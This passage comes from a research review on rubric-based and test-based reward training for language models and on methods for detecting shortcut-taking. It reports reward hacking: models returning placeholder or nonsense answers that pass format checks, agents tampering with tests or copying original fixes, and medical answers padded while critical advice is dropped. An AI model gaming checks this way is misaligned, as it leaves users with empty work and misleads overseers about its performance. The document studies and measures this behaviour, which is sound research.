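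The size of the effect depends partly on the graders' instructions. Graders without the rubric had to pay special attention to false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Those instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but they favor the original model's shorter answers. Graders with different instructions might have penalized the extra length less.

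On HealthBench's prompts, the same comparison showed a much smaller decline. The overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41, and the graders without a rubric preferred the original in about 57% of the comparisons where both methods had a clear winner. Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder results to HealthBench's more balanced criteria. But neither the training nor these graders used those criteria, so they can't explain the smaller fall in the overall rating, and something about the prompts probably does.

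### Criteria that ask whether something is there

A presence-based criterion gives credit when an answer contains something, such as a fact, a list or a warning, while an absence-based criterion gives credit when the answer avoids a fault, such as a false statement. The team had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the medical rubrics. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. The last two rows of the table are absence-based.

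| What the criterion asks for | Example | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A topic | Discusses treatment options | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A list | Gives at least three symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A particular fact | States how blood volume changes in pregnancy | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A safety warning | Advises the user to see a doctor | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
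| A style | Uses clear language without jargon | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Correctness | Contains no medical errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoiding something | Doesn't invent eligibility rules | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Gains were generally larger where a simple addition was enough to pass. Safety warnings improved most, by 35 percentage points, and a model can meet many of those criteria by adding one stock sentence to every answer. Mentioning a topic improved by 23 points, stating a particular fact by 13, and clear style by only 6.

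Checkability is therefore a matter of degree. The solar-panel answer could be graded on four criteria: whether it contains the word "sunlight", mentions that panels need sunlight, states that panels turn sunlight into electricity, and explains this so that a five-year-old understands. A simple program can check only the first, and the other three need a judge. But the second is much more like the first than the fourth, because a single sentence can satisfy it wherever it appears and however poor the rest of the answer is. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the yes/no checklist as easy to combine into a score but coarse.

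The distinction between hard and soft constraints doesn't capture this difference. A rubric made up entirely of what researchers would call soft criteria can still reward the model mostly for mentioning things. The presence-based group is also mixed, since Mahmoud and colleagues include "clear, jargon-free language" in it, which takes judgment to grade.

Criteria that reward mentioning something also explain why rubric training makes answers longer, while many code checks make them shorter. A rule that applies to every word favors short answers, but when a rubric lists things to mention, each additional sentence is another chance to pass. The medical model's average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

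Over the course of training, answers to a given prompt tended to meet more presence-based criteria as they grew longer (a correlation of 0.53). They also made more factual claims (0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect had almost no correlation with these criteria (−0.01). The rating scale counted errors, so the lower ratings for factual correctness may reflect a similar error rate across many more claims, though a patient who reads the whole answer still encounters more false statements.

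The team says these correlations don't establish a cause. It didn't train a model on a rubric with more absence-based criteria, and it ran each training setup only once.

### Same criteria, different arithmetic

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to isolating a cause. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage was the score on each conversation's own criteria. Appropriateness was the score on criteria that doctors had agreed on for many conversations, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text.

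Ordinary rubric training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. A parent needs to know how urgent the fever is, so an answer that covers many topics but fails on that point is close to empty compliance.

The researchers then kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the judge's verdicts became a reward.

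| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Score each criterion and add | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Give credit only when a whole group of criteria is met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Read the whole list and give one score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Adding separate scores accounts for only part of the harm, because replacing the addition recovered between 32% and 38% of the lost appropriateness. Halving the maximum answer length recovered almost none of the loss. The criteria themselves, or the pressure to cover all of them, probably account for much of the remaining harm.

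The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see how the additive reward would change. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A teacher faces a similar incentive when a school pays for test skills and barely measures thinking. The model can leave out advice that requires clinical reasoning and make up the lost reward by mentioning things it already knows.

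The harm also depends on the subject. On comparable measures of appropriateness, scores fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. When two judges compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in writing. They disagreed in science, where one chose the untrained model in about 1% of decided comparisons and the other in about 90%, so the decline in science is much less certain than the decline in medicine. The improvement in writing is relevant to instructions such as "friendly" and "imaginative", which are closer to writing than to medicine, but the researchers don't know what caused it.

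The doctors' criteria for appropriateness are also a written list, so a list can capture judgment if it includes criteria for it. But training may not protect a quality just because the rubric includes it. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained Qwen3-4B on rubrics for general chat, some of which had explicit criteria for conciseness. The total score kept rising while the score on the conciseness criteria steadily fell. Those criteria carried little weight, and the model could score higher by adding content than by leaving it out.

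Xia and colleagues also compared rubric training with training on a reward model. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers to general requests, the original model scored 61.75. With rubric training, its score peaked at 70.79 and averaged 67.41 late in training. Over the same late period, the score averaged 77.08 with the reward model and 78.12 with the two rewards added together. The reward model had an advantage because its developers built it to predict the kind of overall preference that Arena-Hard measures. Rubric training still improved on the original model's score, so the trade-off in medicine doesn't extend to every use of a rubric.

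### When a checklist helps

Splitting a prompt into checklist items can make the reward more accurate, especially if the judge is weak. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Cohere on about 56,000 prompts with the kinds of constraints used in IFEval. The reward came only from a judge, but code could measure how well the trained model complied. DeepSeek R1 wrote a checklist for each prompt, and the reward was the share of items the judge accepted.

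| Judge | One verdict on the whole response | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.8 | 84.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.6 | 85.0 |

The model scored 73.9 on IFEval before training. Giving the judge a checklist raised the score after training with the smaller judge but made almost no difference with the larger one. Training with a code verifier brought the score to 88.9, and a judge with a checklist taught the model checkable behavior almost as well. The team didn't rate the quality of the answers, so we can't tell whether learning this behavior made them worse.

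If a judge's errors on the checklist's *K* items are independent, they tend to cancel out when averaged, and the variance of the average is at most 1/(4*K*). But the checklist also gives partial credit, so responses that don't do everything the user asked still get a positive reward.

The two effects can be calculated from the smaller judge's measured error rates. When it gave one verdict on the whole response, it accepted 47.7% of responses that met every constraint and rejected 66.2% of those that didn't. When it judged single items, it accepted 87.3% of the items that were met and rejected 71.7% of those that weren't. The table gives each reward's average squared error for a prompt with five items, assuming the ideal reward is 1 for full compliance and 0 otherwise.

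| Response | One verdict | Five-item checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all five | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Meets four | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Meets two | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The checklist scores fully compliant responses far more accurately, but it scores nearly compliant ones too high. This does little harm if the missing item is minor. In an example from Dash and colleagues, a user asks for two mystery books with their authors, and an answer without the authors still earns 0.8. An otherwise complete medical answer would also earn 0.8 if the missing item were the instruction to call an ambulance.

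The quality of the checklist mattered as much as the quality of the judge. With the smaller judge, training the starting model for 200 steps on checklists it had written itself raised its IFEval score only to 75.1. Checklists written by DeepSeek R1 raised the score to 82.4, and using the prompts' true constraints as checklist items raised it to 85.9. A poor checklist may omit a requirement or add one the user never asked for, such as that an answer about Paris be "engaging".

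A single verdict on a whole response can also cover things that no rubric item mentions. Dash and colleagues describe a request for two science fiction books in a response that must end with "Happy Reading!". An answer with *1984* and *Brave New World* passes the code checks, but a judge of the whole response might reject it on the grounds that these are political fiction. That verdict counts as an error when measured against the code, though it may be more relevant to the user than whether the closing phrase is there.

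The team also tried having the model judge its own answers, as DeepSeek-V4 does. Without safeguards, the model learned to accept almost everything, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 in 400 steps. A version with safeguards, including training on examples with known verdicts, reached 77.0 after 100 steps.

### When every response gets full marks

Once every response in a group gets full credit for a judged criterion, the criterion is saturated and stops affecting training, as a code check would. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes one run in which, after 600 training steps, all eight responses got full credit on the whole rubric for 41.2% of prompts.

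A skew toward presence-based criteria could correct itself through saturation. If a model soon learns to mention everything on the list, the harder criteria gain influence because only they still distinguish its answers. But at the end of training, the medical model in Mahmoud and colleagues' study met only 42.5% of its presence-based criteria by weight. Those criteria could continue to dominate the reward because the model could still raise its score substantially by adding content.

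The rubric's criteria may also be so easy to meet that they don't separate better responses from worse ones. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write video scripts, and all eight scripts in one group got full marks for including everything the user had requested. The researchers replaced that criterion with one about whether the ending explained the earlier events. One script still got full marks, but another got zero because it said its ghost represented a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

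Tian and colleagues made such replacements throughout training, each time using a language model to compare the current scripts and write new criteria. New criteria that described flaws in those scripts restored differences in score 78.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for those that described desirable qualities. Criteria about flaws also lasted longer. In the second pass through the data, 24.5% of those the team tracked became saturated again, compared with 34.1% of those about desirable qualities.

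On the same twelve quality measures, the original model scored 63.7 out of 100. Training with fixed rubrics raised this to 72.0, and replacing saturated criteria with ones about flaws raised it to 75.8. Five doctoral students compared 60 pairs of scripts from the two trained models, with three rating each pair. By majority vote, they preferred the model with changing criteria in 38 pairs and the one with fixed criteria in 13.

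## Does model-written software show the same pattern, with tests as the check?

Training for programming also relies on a checklist, but a computer applies it by running the code. A unit test calls part of a program with a known input and compares the result with the expected one. *Themis* (2026), which proposes reward models for code, describes running such tests as the dominant source of rewards in this kind of training. Tests check how the code behaves, but usually not whether another programmer can read it, whether its documentation is adequate or whether it fits the project it belongs to. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the developers of the Qwen models, says that unit tests "cover only a thin layer of intent".

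If code passes its tests but a project's maintainers would reject it, the tests are incomplete. That doesn't show that training on tests made the code worse, because the model might have written equally poor code without that training. Researchers have plenty of evidence that tests are incomplete, but they have rarely compared code quality before and after training on tests, or against a comparison run, to see what effect the training has.

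### Passing the tests and getting merged

Maintainers of open-source projects usually review a proposed change, called a patch or pull request, before merging it into the code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared such reviews with test results. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent could not see the tests, which came from the people who had originally done the work, and it passed them 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, each for a different task, and found none ready to merge.

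Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other quality problems, such as verbose code. One had a fault in its core function despite passing. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes per patch to make these four acceptable. The quality problems were roughly as common among the 11 patches that had failed, so passing the tests was a poor guide to the quality of the rest of the work, although four patches are too few for a firm conclusion. METR suggested that RLVR might explain why models do better at work that tests can score, but it studied only one model and did not test this explanation.

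METR (2026) then ran a larger study, in which four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with tests. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, the merge rate still averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

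Some of those patches were rejected because they had poor style or didn't follow the project's standards, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem, which better tests could have caught. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human contributor can revise a patch after a review.

The human patches had all passed the same tests, yet the maintainers rejected about a third of them. The people who wrote these patches had not been trained with a reward for passing tests, so some gap between tests and maintainers' judgment exists even without such training.

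A gap between test pass rates and merge rates that widened from one model to the next would be better evidence that training had an effect. METR found that test pass rates rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the trend may be chance. Code quality also did not decline steadily. It was the main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, though GPT-5 was substantially weaker on it than Anthropic's models.

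### How do the models of 2026 compare?

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had maintainers of 36 projects turn their own standards into rubrics for 150 tasks. The team works at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. A patch gets zero if it fails any criterion the maintainer would insist on, and a weighted score otherwise. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

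One task asks the agent to write a helper function that prints warnings and to use it throughout the program. For a multi-line warning, Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the helper and the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if a programmer later changes where the helper sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. The patch fails the maintainer's rubric for this reason.

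FrontierCode's scores combine quality with correct behavior, so a low score doesn't show which was lacking. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) tested later models on the benchmark and reports a quality penalty of only 1.3 to 7.6 points for the leading ones. The same models fell much further short on security. On SusVibes, a benchmark of tasks in real projects, the share of their solutions that passed the security tests was 38 to 44 percentage points lower than the share that passed the functional tests.

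Kadam also compared programs by 13 models, ranging from Claude Opus 5.5 to small open ones. Models that solved more problems from recent programming contests also wrote code with fewer maintainability problems per line (a correlation of −0.96) and got better readability ratings from an LLM judge (0.90). Solving more problems had little relation to how efficiently the code ran (0.22). If training on tests usually made code much less maintainable, the models that solved the most problems would probably not write the most maintainable code. But they also have advantages over the weaker models in size and training data, which could hide a modest decline in maintainability caused by training on tests.

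Model-written code lags in both security and speed, although a program can measure either one by attacking the code or counting the instructions it executes. The models' weaknesses therefore don't match the division between checkable and fuzzy requirements. Ordinary tests may explain the pattern better, since they pass a slow or insecure function as long as its output is correct.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) also suggests that test-based rankings miss differences in code quality. Four current models score within 0.9 points of one another on DeepSWE, which measures whether agents complete software tasks correctly. The same models are 34.8 points apart on the paper's new benchmark, whose expert-written rubrics deny credit for changes that a reviewer would reject. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranks third on DeepSWE and sixth on the new benchmark. Quality may explain only part of the wider spread, because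 the new tasks also involve unfamiliar code and allow partial credit. The researchers therefore call the comparison indicative.

### Is the code harder to build on?

A more direct way to measure maintainability is to have someone change the code later. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, did this with agents instead of people. They removed some functions from a real project and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only cases where the agent's version passed the project's existing tests, as the human original did. An agent then worked on the project's next issue twice, once starting from the human code and once from the agent's.

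The team tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the agent resolved fewer issues when it started from agent code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. In 64% of the cases where only one version led to success, it was the human version. The average drop was 8.2 points for reorganizing code and 4.1 for fixing bugs.

Standard measures of code complexity generally didn't explain the difference. The clearest predictors were small changes in how the code validated inputs and handled errors, which the existing tests had not caught. Part of the disadvantage may come from the method, because the tests for the next issue were written for the human project and may depend on details the agent had no reason to reproduce.

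*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) examined 100 sequences of changes to 50 Python projects and reached a different conclusion. Agents again did worse when they built on their own earlier work instead of the developers'. But the researchers traced the worse performance to earlier changes that had left tests failing, not to code that was harder to maintain. Patel and colleagues had excluded versions that failed the existing tests, so such failures can't explain their result. In both studies, though, the agents' later difficulties seem to come mainly from what the code does, not from how readable it is.

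Records from real projects are more favorable to agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracks 26,283 patches for 90 days after each was merged. Projects undid patches from OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human ones and patches from Devin about 1.3 times as often, with no clear difference for three other agents. Code from all five agents needed no measurably greater number of later changes per line than human code. These figures cover only accepted patches, so review may already have removed the worst code. The agents may also have had easier tasks.

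Formulas for code quality can also give conflicting results. *SWE-CI* (2026) reports that, on tasks models had solved, their code scored better than human code on Pylint, which checks conventions such as naming and line length, but worse on the maintainability index, which reflects complexity. The index is a poor measure of substance, and Kadam cites a case in which effectively empty output scored 100% on it. The split is therefore weak evidence that models get the format right and the substance wrong.

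### What happens when the reward changes?

Kadam reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve generated code, with a search that ran to October 2026. Of the 124 that changed a model's training, only 15 measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve. Some studies have documented models exploiting tests during reinforcement learning, but Kadam found no study that measured how this affects code quality.

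Models from *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* could help answer the question. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained four models with different rewards, including one based only on tests and one based only on static checks, which analyze code without running it. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the test reward raised the score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from 88.4% to 91.5%, while the static-check reward lowered it to 85.4%. For Dream-Coder, the static-check reward raised the score from 70.1% to 73.8%, and the test reward lowered it to 68.3%. A reward for something other than passing tests can therefore improve test results, although each of these changes involves only a few problems. Every benchmark in the study measures whether programs pass tests, so the results don't show which reward produced more readable code.

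Two other groups improved the test-based reward itself. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes two training runs on the same 4,889 tasks that differed only in their tests. One used the original tests, which the researchers had found accepted shortcuts, and the other used strengthened versions. The run with the stronger tests scored 59.1 after 200 steps, while the other reached 55.5 in 350 steps. Loose tests made the training less effective, but the comparison doesn't cover how well the agents wrote their code.

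Qwen's developers found a case of empty compliance, in which agents passed tests by looking up the original fix or tampering with the tests. They removed tasks whose tests didn't match the instructions and began monitoring how agents reached their solutions. Across three versions of SWE-bench, these changes cut the share of tasks that agents passed by such means from 28.6% to 0.6% and raised the share they solved legitimately from 40.2% to 60.5%. The figures don't measure readability or documentation.

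Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, added a quality reward to the tests:

*r* = α · *r*(quality) + (1 − α) · *r*(function)

The quality reward is 1 if an analysis program finds no security or maintainability problems and 0 otherwise. The function reward is the share of tests that the code passes. When the two are weighted equally (α = 0.5), a tidy program that runs but fails every test earns 0.5, the same as a correct program with one missing type annotation (a note of what kind of data a function expects). In early experiments that rewarded quality alone, the model learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments, because the analyzer finds no problems in them.

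Models of three sizes trained with both rewards outperformed every alternative method on a set of database tasks in both function and security, so improving one did not have to worsen the other. The study's comparisons, including a run with tests alone, measure quality with the same kind of analyzer that supplied the reward. They can show that a model learned to satisfy the analyzer, but not that a maintainer would prefer its code.

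In his own experiment, Kadam trained two Gemma 4 models with GRPO to write code that passed its tests and had no analyzer findings. In the comparison below, each model wrote four programs per task both before and after training. A selection program kept the one with the fewest serious findings among those that passed the visible tests.

| Measure | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainability problems per 1,000 lines, by analyzer | 19.2 → 12.9 | 20.7 → 14.0 |
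| Programs with a security problem, by analyzer | 35.6% → 27.7% | 38.3% → 28.9% |
| Readability and maintainability, by LLM judge (1 to 5) | 4.48 → 4.51 | 4.27 → 4.44 |
| Web programs that work and resist attack | 40.1% → 38.2% | 37.1% → 38.5% |
| Recent contest problems solved | 29.1% → 28.1% | 24.1% → 22.8% |

The analyzer found about a third fewer maintainability problems after training, but the judge's rating clearly rose for only one of the two models, and that rise was small. Ratings by Kadam and a second engineer, pooled across both models, rose by 0.07 on the same scale, well within the margin of error of 0.26. Neither the share of web programs that worked and resisted real attacks nor success on contest problems changed measurably.

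Both measures improved, but training improved what the analyzer counts, which is itself an automated check, much more than what people noticed. The ratings also had limited room to rise, because choosing the best of four programs had raised the larger model's rating from 3.74 to 4.48 before any training. Kadam did not train a model on tests alone, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the analyzer reward prevented a decline in quality or whether quality would not have declined without it.

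## How can a shift toward checkable behavior be detected?

Kadam also collected ratings that were not used in the reward, so he could tell that training had improved what the analyzer counts more than what people notice. The reward alone cannot show this difference, because a code check gives the one-word answer "config" the same score as a full explanation. The average reward rises whether a model learns to meet constraints with good answers, with empty ones, or at the expense of everything else.

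The reward can also keep rising after training has stopped helping. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with a weak judge, the training reward was at or near its highest at the last checkpoint, but the panel of stronger models gave its best scores to checkpoints from the middle of training. Benchmarks that use the same kind of check share this weakness. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that scored 90.0% on IFEval while often taking shortcuts. The paper's best model with a safeguard against shortcuts scored 87.43%.

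A developer therefore needs a measurement that the reward doesn't include. They can rate answers with the constraint removed from the prompt or measure the exploitation rate, but both need strong judges at every checkpoint. Some other methods need fewer resources or measure something narrower.

### Trip wires

A trip wire pairs a prompt that invites a known shortcut with a pattern that detects the shortcut. For example, a user asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, such as `<<title>>`. The code check accepts any text between double angle brackets, so a model can pass by returning the placeholder `<<title>>`. The trip wire's pattern matches only that placeholder.

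Guo and colleagues wrote patterns for four kinds of shortcut:

- copying a formatting placeholder, such as `<<title>>` or `[name]`
- filling a list with dummy entries
- reaching a required count by repetition, as in "p p p"
- copying section markers without writing the sections

They then calculate a hack rate:

hack rate = (1/|*T*|) Σ *h*(*I*)

Here *T* is the set of trap prompts, and *h*(*I*) is 1 if the answer to prompt *I* matches at least one of that prompt's patterns and 0 otherwise. If 12 of 80 answers match, the hack rate is 15%, even if some of those 12 match two patterns.

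When the team trained a model on code checks alone, its hack rate reached 65.7%. In the paper's main comparison, adding a judge that checks whether the answer fulfills the request cut the rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. One prompt asked whether a restaurant review was positive or negative, and required the answer to be in capitals, with at least two passages in italics and fewer than three uses of the letter "y". A model trained without that judge passed all three checks without answering the question, replying "IT IS \*ITALIC TEXT\* OF \*TEXT\* IS SO \*TEXT\* OF THE DAY".

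Guo and colleagues keep the trip wires out of the reward. If a developer deducted a point for every match, training would make `<<title>>` less likely, but it could make `<<my title>>` more likely, because that string passes the code check without matching the pattern. The hack rate would fall even though the model still wrote no real titles. Choosing among many training runs by hack rate creates a weaker form of the same problem, since it favors runs whose shortcuts the patterns miss.

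Matching patterns takes almost no compute, but someone has to write the prompts and patterns by hand. The patterns catch only shortcuts that somebody has thought of, so a pattern for placeholders would miss "config". They can also flag good answers, such as a letter template that contains `[author]` because the user asked for placeholders. Because the prompts are designed to elicit shortcuts, a hack rate of 15% doesn't mean that 15% of ordinary answers are empty. The rate is most useful for comparing checkpoints of one model, including the model before training.

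### The self-internalization gap

The self-internalization gap, which Mahmoud and colleagues developed for training on rubrics, needs neither known shortcuts nor an outside judge. It measures how differently a model behaves when it can see the rubric. During training the model sees only the user's prompt. To calculate the gap, the researchers put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the same model finds each answer with the rubric and without it:

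gap = average of [log *p*(answer | prompt) − log *p*(answer | prompt and rubric)]

Each log-probability is an average per token, so long answers don't dominate. Suppose the model writes a solar-panel answer while it can see the rubric, and the average log-probability per token is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.4 without it. The gap is −0.5. If later training raises the log-probability without the rubric to −1.1, the gap shrinks to −0.2. A gap near zero means the model has learned to write without the rubric much as it would with it.

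In all four main runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two curves that climb early in training and then level off will correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap peaked (came closest to zero) within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. With the weak medical judge, both peaks came at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter model and at step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter model. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's reward at step 400.

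A developer can therefore stop training when the gap stops closing. Measured by panel reward, the benefit of this rule would have been small in those three runs. Following it would have given a panel reward at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for stopping at the highest training reward.

The gap could also close because the model gets worse at using the rubric. The researchers tested this by having the panel grade answers the model wrote with the rubric in view. In the weak-judge medical run, those answers earned between 0.75 and 0.83 of the available reward throughout training. Longer answers don't explain the pattern either, because answers grew most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stopped closing.

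The method catches a model that is exploiting its judge, but it can miss one that is neglecting qualities outside the rubric, because the gap doesn't measure them. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, even though graders without the rubric preferred the original model's answers.

The gap also doesn't apply directly to code-checked constraints, because the user's prompt already states them. The closest equivalent is the probability of an answer given the request alone, which Yoon and colleagues measured. This probability fell as answers got worse, but when they rewarded it directly, it rose above its starting level while the answers became repetitive and poor. The measure is therefore useful only while it isn't part of the reward.

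### Changing what shouldn't matter

A perturbation test takes an answer that has passed the check, changes something irrelevant to the task's purpose and checks the answer again. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to logic puzzles in which a model must find the rule that decides which way trains travel. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A proper answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car", but a model can take a shortcut and list the directions, as in "train0 goes east, train1 goes west". Both answers pass the ordinary check because it only tests whether the answer gives the right direction for each listed train.

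The researchers then rename the trains t1 and t2, keep the colors the same and run the check again on the same answer. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because there is no longer a train0. They call this isomorphic perturbation testing, because the two puzzles have the same logical structure. The test also catches lists disguised as rules, such as "a train goes east if it has car0_1 or car1_1". It needs only the model's output, so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

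Across 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 took 4 such shortcuts, GPT-5 mini took 83 at its highest reasoning effort, and GPT-5 nano took 368. Models that the researchers believe were not trained with RLVR took none. The researchers describe shortcuts as consistent among RLVR models, but three of the eight RLVR configurations they tested also took none.

Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained the same seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model twice, once with the ordinary check as the reward and once with the check on renamed trains. In the first run, the model's scores on the two checks stayed close until about step 250, but by step 500 it scored about 3.5 points higher, out of 10, on the ordinary check. In the second run, the two scores stayed close throughout. Code supplied the reward in both runs, so the shortcut came from the looseness of the ordinary check, and the stricter check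 prevented it.

The method requires a change that cannot affect a good answer. Logic guarantees that renaming the trains is such a change. For a minimum length, a developer could delete repeated sentences and count the words again. A padded answer would then be too short, but a full explanation would still pass. No comparable edit exists for "friendly", although a developer can test a judge by rewording an answer without changing its meaning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews a study of a model trained with rewards from a judge of reasoning steps. When the researchers rephrased the model's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared.

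### One intent in two wordings

These methods mainly test for exploitation, so they provide little evidence about unequal gains or trade-offs. A paired-wording test, based on the practice of writing a fit criterion for a vague requirement, would cover all three degrees of the shift. This reference proposes the test; it is not an established method.

The researcher writes each intent twice, once as a fit criterion that code can check and once in fuzzy words. For example, "at least 160 words" might be paired with "explain it fully", and "no sentence longer than 12 words" with "make it easy to follow when read aloud". Training uses only the fit criteria, and code computes the reward. Before and after training, the model answers new requests in both wordings. People, or a judge that had no role in training, then decide whether each answer serves the intent. They don't know whether the answer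 came from before or after training, or which wording the prompt used.

The numbers below are invented to show how the results would differ.

| Measure | Before training | No shift | Unequal gains | Trade-off | Empty compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit criterion: answers that pass the check | 60% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Fit criterion: passing answers that serve the intent | 80% | 85% | 80% | 80% | 45% |
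| Fuzzy wording: answers that serve the intent | 60% | 90% | 65% | 50% | 60% |

The training reward measures only the first row, which is the same after training in every case. The third row distinguishes unequal gains from a trade-off, and the second shows empty compliance. In the last column, the share of all answers that both pass and serve the intent falls from 48% (80% of the 60% that passed) to about 43%, even though the pass rate rises by 35 points. A real model could show both a trade-off and empty compliance.

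A trade-off might also affect qualities unrelated to the trained criteria, such as friendliness. The researcher should therefore write pairs for perhaps 20 intents and randomly choose ten to train on. If fuzzy performance improves on the trained intents and falls on the others, the model has learned the intents behind the trained criteria but has become worse at other qualities. A second run of the same length without the constraint reward would show how much of any change comes from other parts of training.

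Judging the answers takes the most work. If the starting rate is 60%, judging 400 answers from before training and 400 from after gives a standard error of about 3.5 points for the change, which is too large to confirm a rise to 65%. With 1,500 of each, the standard error is about 1.8 points. Testing two wordings before and after training would then require 6,000 answers, or about 200 hours of reading at two minutes each. A judge model could do most of the grading if people graded a sample to measure its errors.

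The test also assumes that both wordings express the same intent. If the criterion is poor, many passing answers will miss the intent even before training. The comparison over time allows for this because it measures any fall from the starting figure, whether that is 80% or something else.

### Is code the cause?

The paired-wording test can show that a shift happened, but not that scoring with code caused it. Testing the cause requires an experiment that keeps the constraints fixed and changes only whether code or a judge scores them. The training algorithm receives only the scores, so if the code and the judge gave every answer the same verdict, the two runs would differ only by chance. Any effect of using code must therefore come from differences between its verdicts and the judge's, and the experiment has to separate the kinds of difference.

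The judge makes more mistakes than the code, and its mistakes follow patterns. It might accept a 150-word answer because it looks long, or reject "config" as a useless reply even though it meets the constraint. Rejecting "config" counts as an error when the judge is compared with the code, but it could protect answer quality. Four runs with the same starting model, prompts and number of steps could separate the effect of the number of mistakes from the effect of their pattern. In all four runs, the same separate judge gives pass/fail verdicts on the fuzzy constraints.

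| Run | Reward for the checkable constraints |
|---|---|
| Exact code | The program's verdict |
| Noisy code | The program's verdict, with random errors at the judge's rates |
| Judge | The judge's verdict |
| No constraint reward | None |

If fuzzy performance is lower in the first three runs than in the fourth, and by the same amount in each, the cause is rewarding a list of checkable constraints, whether code or a judge checks them. If it falls with both kinds of code but not with the judge, the pattern in the judge's verdicts prevented the drop. If it falls only with exact code, the likely cause is the strength of a precise signal.

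Matching the judge's overall accuracy would not be enough. When 90% of answers comply, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate but teaches the model nothing. Gupta and Joshi describe a better measure:

*J* = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A perfect verifier has a *J* of 1, and one that accepts everything has a *J* of 0. If errors are random, the strength of the training signal is roughly proportional to *J*. Matching *J* alone isn't enough, because false positives can do more harm than false negatives. In a programming experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, two kinds of noise each gave the verifier a *J* of 0.3, but the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives. Without noise, it scored 20.8. The noisy code should therefore match the false positive and false negative rates separately.

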